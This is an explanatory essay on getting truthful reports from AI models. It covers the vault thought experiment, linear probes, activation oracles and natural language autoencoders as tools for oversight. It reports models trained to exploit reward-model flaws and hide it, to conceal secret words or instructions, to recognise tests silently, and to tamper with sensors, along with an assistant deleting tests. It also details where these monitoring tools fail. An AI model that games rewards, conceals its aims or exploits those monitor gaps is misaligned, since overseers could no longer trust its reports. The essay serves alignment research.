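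If the problem is one of encoding, an overseer can ask for the missing information, such as which law applies or whether the assistant checked the backup itself. If people dispute the concept, someone has to choose a standard, and a model that reports "no deception" has already applied one without showing it. The overseer can avoid part of this problem by asking about the parts of the concept instead of asking for a verdict. In the case of the deleted tests, the overseer could ask whether the assistant represented the program as faulty, whether it expected the reader to believe otherwise, and whether it deleted the tests for that reason. People who disagree about what "deceive" means can still agree on what would count as an answer to each question.

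## Do shared concepts make a model's reports true?

A model may give a false answer to a question even when it and its overseer agree on what would count as an answer. Similarly, a perfectly encoded interlingua sentence can record that a bridge is open when it is closed. The overseer therefore needs a reason to believe a report, in addition to the shared code that makes it readable.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge," by Christiano and colleagues, is about how people could get a reason to believe a model's reports. Its main example is a vault whose security system has more information about the room than the vault's owner does.

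### The diamond in the vault

An AI system called SmartVault protects a diamond by operating a building full of sensors, locks and other devices. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow most of the system's plans. A network called the predictor takes recent video and a proposed series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good the predicted videos look, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The system then searches for actions that should lead to a good video.

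The search may find a plan that keeps the video looking right without protecting the diamond. For example, someone could swap the diamond for a glass copy or feed the camera an old recording. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must represent such tampering, because otherwise it could not predict what the camera will show afterwards. If the owner could ask the predictor whether the video shows what is happening in the room, a "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the plan worked.

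People already have every concept in this question. The owner could also install more cameras, but a capable enough system might fool those too. Christiano and colleagues dislike a situation where people keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system.

They therefore consider a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in English. People would train it on situations they understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. They would hope it also answers truthfully in situations they do not understand.

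### Two reporters that agree on every case people can check

This training could produce a direct translator, which takes what the predictor represents and translates it into human concepts. It could also produce a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the same video and actions. The two rules are:

```
direct translator:  answer = Read(q, c(P_model(m | o)))
human simulator:    answer = Read(q, P_human(h | o))
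```

Here *q* is the question and *o* is the observation, which consists of the actions and the video, including the part the network predicts. P_model is the network's probability for each state of the vault, *m*, described in the network's terms. P_human is a person's probability for each state, *h*, described in human terms. The correspondence *c* translates the network's states into human ones, and Read looks up the answer to *q* in the translated state.

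Suppose a thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a flawless recording. The network might assign a probability of 0.97 to states in which the diamond is in the thief's bag. The correspondence maps these states to "not on the pedestal", so the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone. A person who sees only the recording might assign a probability of 0.99 to "on the pedestal", so the human simulator answers that the diamond is still on the pedestal.

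| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and hangs up a crooked photograph | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes it and plays a flawless recording | The diamond | No | Yes |

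People can reliably label only the first three cases. The two rules give the same answers there, so they get the same score in training, and another million cases of the same kind would not separate them. Labeling mistakes can even favor the human simulator. If a flawless recording fools the people labeling the videos and they label it "yes", the human simulator's answer matches the label and the direct translator's does not.

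The last step in both rules is to read an answer from states described in human terms, so the human simulator uses "diamond" and "pedestal" exactly as people do. When the natural latents theorem guarantees that the network's state determines the answer, it still does not show which rule a reporter will learn.

### Which rule is easier to learn?

When several rules fit the examples equally well, training may favour one that is simple to specify. The direct translator needs the correspondence *c*, which could be very complicated if the network represents the vault using concepts people have no words for. The human simulator instead needs a model of how people interpret videos, and people's picture of the world may be fairly simple. A predictor that has to anticipate the guards' actions may already contain such a model.

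Shared concepts, however, could make a direct translator more likely, though they wouldn't guarantee one. If the network has a variable for the diamond's location with nearly the same values as the human one, *c* may do little more than copy that variable. The human simulator would still have to reproduce a person's whole chain of reasoning from the pixels.

Christiano and colleagues find it unclear whether gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a network's weights, would produce a human simulator or some other rule. This uncertainty is enough for them to reject the method, because they want one that works even in the worst case. An engineer who would accept a method that usually works could still try it and test the result.

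One proposal for favouring the direct translator compares a flawless recording with a very similar one in which the clock on the wall jumps back by a minute. The direct translator reports the diamond missing in both cases. The human simulator reports it missing in the flawed case but present in the flawless one, although almost nothing in the vault has changed. Training could penalise such sudden changes in the report, but engineers would need to know which changes in the network's states count as small. If they judged this by how the video looks, they would bring back the human point of view they were trying to avoid.

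### Does the predictor represent the answer?

A reporter can reveal only what the predictor represents, and the case that the predictor represents tampering is stronger than the case that it represents the diamond's location. To predict the video, the predictor has to represent that a recording has replaced the live picture. After that, the diamond's location no longer affects the video, so a predictor trained only to predict video could stop tracking it. An honest reporter might be able to tell the owner that the camera is not showing the room but not where the diamond is, though that would still be enough to reject the plan.

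Christiano and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the predictor and the person both reason with Bayesian networks, which are diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend on which. They expect real neural networks to be messier and to mix this kind of reasoning with shortcuts, but they doubt that this would make honest reporting easier. The simplification is fair in a search for possible failures, but it gives no estimate of how often a real reporter would be a human simulator.

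### The debate over automated ontology identification

People might be able to use the reporter's own answers to enlarge the set of labelled cases step by step. Some researchers studied an idealised method of this kind, which they called automated ontology identification. It takes a predictor and a finite set of correctly labelled easy cases, and it produces a reporter that is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no" and to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set. The reporter may still answer "no" when the truth is "yes".

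Engineers could extend these seemingly modest guarantees by applying the method repeatedly. If they start with 1,000 labelled cases and the reporter adds one safe "yes", they can run the method again with 1,001. Under the right assumptions, they could start with a finite list of easy cases and continue until the reporter answered every case correctly.

The researchers found this suspicious. In one example, a surgical robot turns a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all look healthy, but its body can no longer use any food on Earth, so it starves. The same change does no harm to a diamond. A reporter seems to need information about what people value to know that the change matters for the dog and not for the diamond, and the easy cases don't contain that information. The researchers hoped to prove from this that such a method is impossible, but they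 found no formal contradiction.

Critics replied that a reporter does not have to settle every strange case. It could answer "ambiguous", and the system could search for plans in which the diamond is clearly safe. Many other cases, such as the theft behind the flawless recording, have a clear answer that people cannot see, and these are the ones that matter for the vault. The critics added that the argument assumes the method works from any starting set. If those sets include unclear cases, that is already a huge assumption, and its huge consequences should not be surprising.

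This reply explains most of the mystery, but it does not guarantee that the reporter never gives a false "yes". Without that guarantee, repetition is dangerous because every later round would learn from an earlier mistake. If each round has a 1% chance of adding a false "yes", the chance of at least one in 100 rounds is 63%.

### Probes and activation oracles

Researchers can now try out reporters on real language models. The simplest kind is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

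```
score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b
```

The *h* values are the numbers in the activation. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that high accuracy means people can decode the property from the activation. Low accuracy may mean that the activation lacks the information or that the probe is too simple to find it.

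A probe for the diamond would have the same problem as the reporter. A score that tracks whether the video shows a diamond would fit the easy labels as well as a score that tracks whether the diamond is there. A probe also measures only the distinction its labels define.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers any question about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) started from a copy of the model they wanted to study. They inserted the activations at placeholder positions in a prompt and added a question in ordinary English, such as whether the original text was positive. They trained the oracles on about a million examples: questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict the words just before or after the activations.

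They then tested the oracles on models that hide something. In one test, other researchers had trained 20 models to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The word was not in the prompt either. The oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the models. In another test, models followed secret instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind. The best oracles matched or beat every other method on three of the four kinds of audit.

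These results are encouraging because the oracles were not trained on activations from the models with secrets. But their training still relied on questions whose answers researchers already knew, as in the vault example.

#### Answers from the wrong source

An oracle can also give a correct answer without learning anything about the model it is supposed to describe. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two older methods for putting activations into words, one of which Karvonen and colleagues had built on. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency. As a comparison, they gave a language model the original text and the question, but no activations. The scores are averages over six kinds of question:

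| Model | Trained to read activations | Untrained, with activations inserted | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Methods that used only the text matched or beat those that used activations. Li and colleagues then made the two models' knowledge differ. When the describing model had learned a fact that the other model had not, it often answered from its own knowledge. An overseer could then believe that the other model had learned a dangerous fact when only the describing model had.

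The opposite error is also possible. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained models to hide words such as "leaf" and "moon", then trained oracles on those models' activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model hiding a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model hiding the same word. They had expected each oracle to become especially good at naming the word its own model hid.

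Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but failed to report it. This is plausibly because the word was present in every training example and so never helped the oracle tell one answer from another. Every oracle did worse on models that refused to discuss their secret at all, and the differences between oracles were smaller there. An overseer therefore can't treat an oracle's failure to mention a concept as evidence that the concept is missing, especially if the oracle learned from the suspect model itself.

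### Natural language autoencoders as a round trip

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, but training a natural language autoencoder does not. Its activation verbaliser describes an activation in English, and a second model, the reconstructor, tests the description by rebuilding the activation from it. This is like translating a Russian sentence into an interlingua and back into Russian. As with the dictionaries that swap "buy" and "sell", the reconstructor can succeed even if the description is wrong.

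Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. They give Claude Opus 4.5 many short texts and ask it to guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They train one copy, the verbaliser, to produce these guesses from activations, and the other to turn the guesses back into activations. They then train the two copies together to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, with a penalty if the verbaliser's style drifts too far from where it started.

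Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the share of variance recovered:

```
share recovered = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations)
                      / (average squared distance from the mean activation)
```

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 10 from their mean, and the rebuilt ones lie at an average squared distance of 3 from the originals, the share recovered is 0.7. A system that always returned the mean would score 0. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored roughly 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the guesses, and between 0.6 and 0.8 after joint training. A score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. The rate of false claims about the text stayed about the same throughout joint training, while the scores rose.

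The two halves might have developed a private code, since even the human users of the Universal Networking Language drifted into dialects. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructor did only slightly worse with the altered descriptions, so it appears to use the ordinary meaning of the words.

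### Why a false description can rebuild an activation

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a revealing experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares an autoencoder trained in the usual way with one that started from deliberately false descriptions. For one text about a Latin American textile workshop, Claude had written that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model then judged how many of each autoencoder's claims were true of the text:

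| Starting descriptions | Share recovered at first | Share recovered at the end | True claims at first | True claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder with almost no true claims rebuilt activations nearly as well as the other, probably in part because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Another autoencoder, trained only on the final paragraphs of Claude's guesses, which describe that last word, reached 0.67. The false details may also have stayed close enough to the subject to help the reconstructor.

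The round trip removes words that take up space without helping the reconstructor. When Claude worked a love of ancient Carthage into its guesses, mentions of Carthage fell to 0.6% of descriptions within 200 training steps. False words can still remain if they help the reconstructor.

These autoencoders were unusually inaccurate, and the experiment used one small model and little data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate. The text supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named things and 24% of those about details. However, its share recovered was lower, at 0.61.

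*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* divides a description into a part that identifies an activation and a part that explains what it does. Suppose a description reads "active on words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately'; the model is deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may need only the words about "sorry" to find the right activation. Replacing the rest with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" might hardly change the score. The paper accepts that explanatory words can affect the reconstruction, but they raise the score by bringing the rebuilt activation closer to the original, whether or not they are true.

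#### The right activation and the wrong account

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* tests this difference on one released autoencoder. In each comparison, the winning description was the one that the reconstructor turned into an activation closer to the original activation. The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. Another model then changed one claim in the original description, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", and left nearly all the other words alone. The original description beat these false versions only 60.2% of the time.

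With 35 conversations and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing. The test also treated the original description as true, though such descriptions are often false. Still, the contrast with 320 out of 320 is large, and it fits Chalnev's finding that descriptions could pick out the right activation among 1,000 candidates, but simple probes classified the same activations better than the descriptions did.

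All these false claims were about the conversation, which an overseer could read. The experiment included no claims about what the model intended. The test also compared the reconstructor's output with the real activation, an advantage that no overseer has.

In the vault example, a description might leave out the theft. Suppose the contents of the video account for most of the variation in the activations and the tampering accounts for 1%. A verbaliser with limited space could describe the video, omit the tampering and lose very little of its score. Because the verbaliser starts from guesses based on the text, it may also tend to say what a reader would say, as a human simulator does. But the joint training pushes it to describe whatever the activation contains, which could include things no reader would notice.

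### Evidence from audits

Natural language autoencoders have nevertheless helped researchers find real problems. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the foreign language appeared in the descriptions long before the model used it, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. They therefore looked for training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, and found some.

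They also gave auditing agents a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden aim. Its developers had trained it on invented documents about flaws in the models that score AI answers during training, then trained it to exploit those flaws and conceal that it was doing so. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Agents that used a natural language autoencoder could discover the underlying cause of the model's odd behaviours without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not help. However, natural language autoencoders did not help agents find significantly more of those behaviours, and ones that read a later layer did not mention the cause.

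In another study, the researchers looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. They read descriptions at 50 points in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test. They flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 sets of tests, including seven in which the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged 4% of ordinary coding conversations. In a test that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, however, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own words.

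Flags became more common when the researchers pushed the activations toward suspicion and generally less common when they made the prompts more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a state representing an artificial-looking prompt would respond to both changes in the same way, even if the model had no belief about being tested. The audit is good evidence that something in the model separates tests from ordinary use, but weaker evidence that the descriptions of it are accurate.

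#### Tests with known answers

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model has but can't easily report. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify an author's age or native language, or the period a book came from, using either the text itself or descriptions of the model's activations. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with the descriptions. This partly answers the objection by Li and colleagues, because the text alone was not enough for the same model. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better from the text alone, so an overseer with a strong model may need the descriptions less.

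Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions could explain a mistake. Qwen answered 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the right option, followed by one in which it marked a wrong option. If Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had caused the mistake. They then checked whether another model could identify from the description which mistakes the square had caused. Performance improved during the first 100 training steps but not afterwards, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in a different situation.

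More training did not always help on other tests either. Descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind a mathematical answer, even as reconstruction improved. Rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate. But the descriptions became vague and cautious when this was done throughout training, so the researchers limited it to a short final phase.

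Descriptions can also respond systematically to changes in activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen" by taking the activation for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman". At the best position, descriptions of the resulting activations named the expected fourth word 80–87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. By describing how models' activations had changed, they also recovered most of the secret words the models had been trained to hide, but the method did worse than the best existing methods at detecting harmful training.

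### Changing the state that a description refers to

A stronger test is to change the activation and check whether the model behaves as expected from the description. In an earlier experiment discussed in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" was active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the answer hadn't changed to California's capital, that would have been evidence against the label.

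Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a similar test with descriptions. While Opus 4.6 was completing a poem, a description suggested that it planned to end the line with "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another test, a hidden hint had led the model to give even numbers when the user asked for odd ones. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made it give odd numbers more often.

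These experiments show that the words are connected to something that affects the model's behaviour. They do not prove that the original state was a plan or a belief about rewards, since the added activation might simply act like a new instruction. The paper on identifying without explaining therefore suggests testing each explanation separately:

1. Researchers change only the part of the description that explains what the state does.
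2. They check whether the rebuilt activation changes. If it does not, the reconstruction score gives no support to the explanation.
3. If it does change, they use the difference to alter the model's activation and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts.

A failed prediction can also be hard to interpret. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Some features responded strongly to one name, and disabling one of them made GPT-2 less likely to choose that name. But with 15 of these features disabled at once, it still chose the right name in 98% of cases, probably because the network had the same information elsewhere. If disabling a state changes nothing, its label may be false, or other parts of the network may compensate.

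To test a reporter on the vault problem, researchers would need cases in which they know the truth but people watching the video are fooled. They could build a simulated vault, record where the diamond is at every moment and show the people who label the videos only what the camera sees. They would train the reporter on cases that people can judge correctly, then test it on recordings that show no sign of tampering. A human simulator would report that the diamond is still there, while a direct translator would report the tampering.

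Passing this test would be good evidence, but it would not prove that a more capable system's reports are true. The reporter might have learned to answer as a better-informed person would, such as the researcher who can see the simulator's records. Its reports would then be wrong only when a plan could fool that person too, and in those cases nobody would have a record to check them against.
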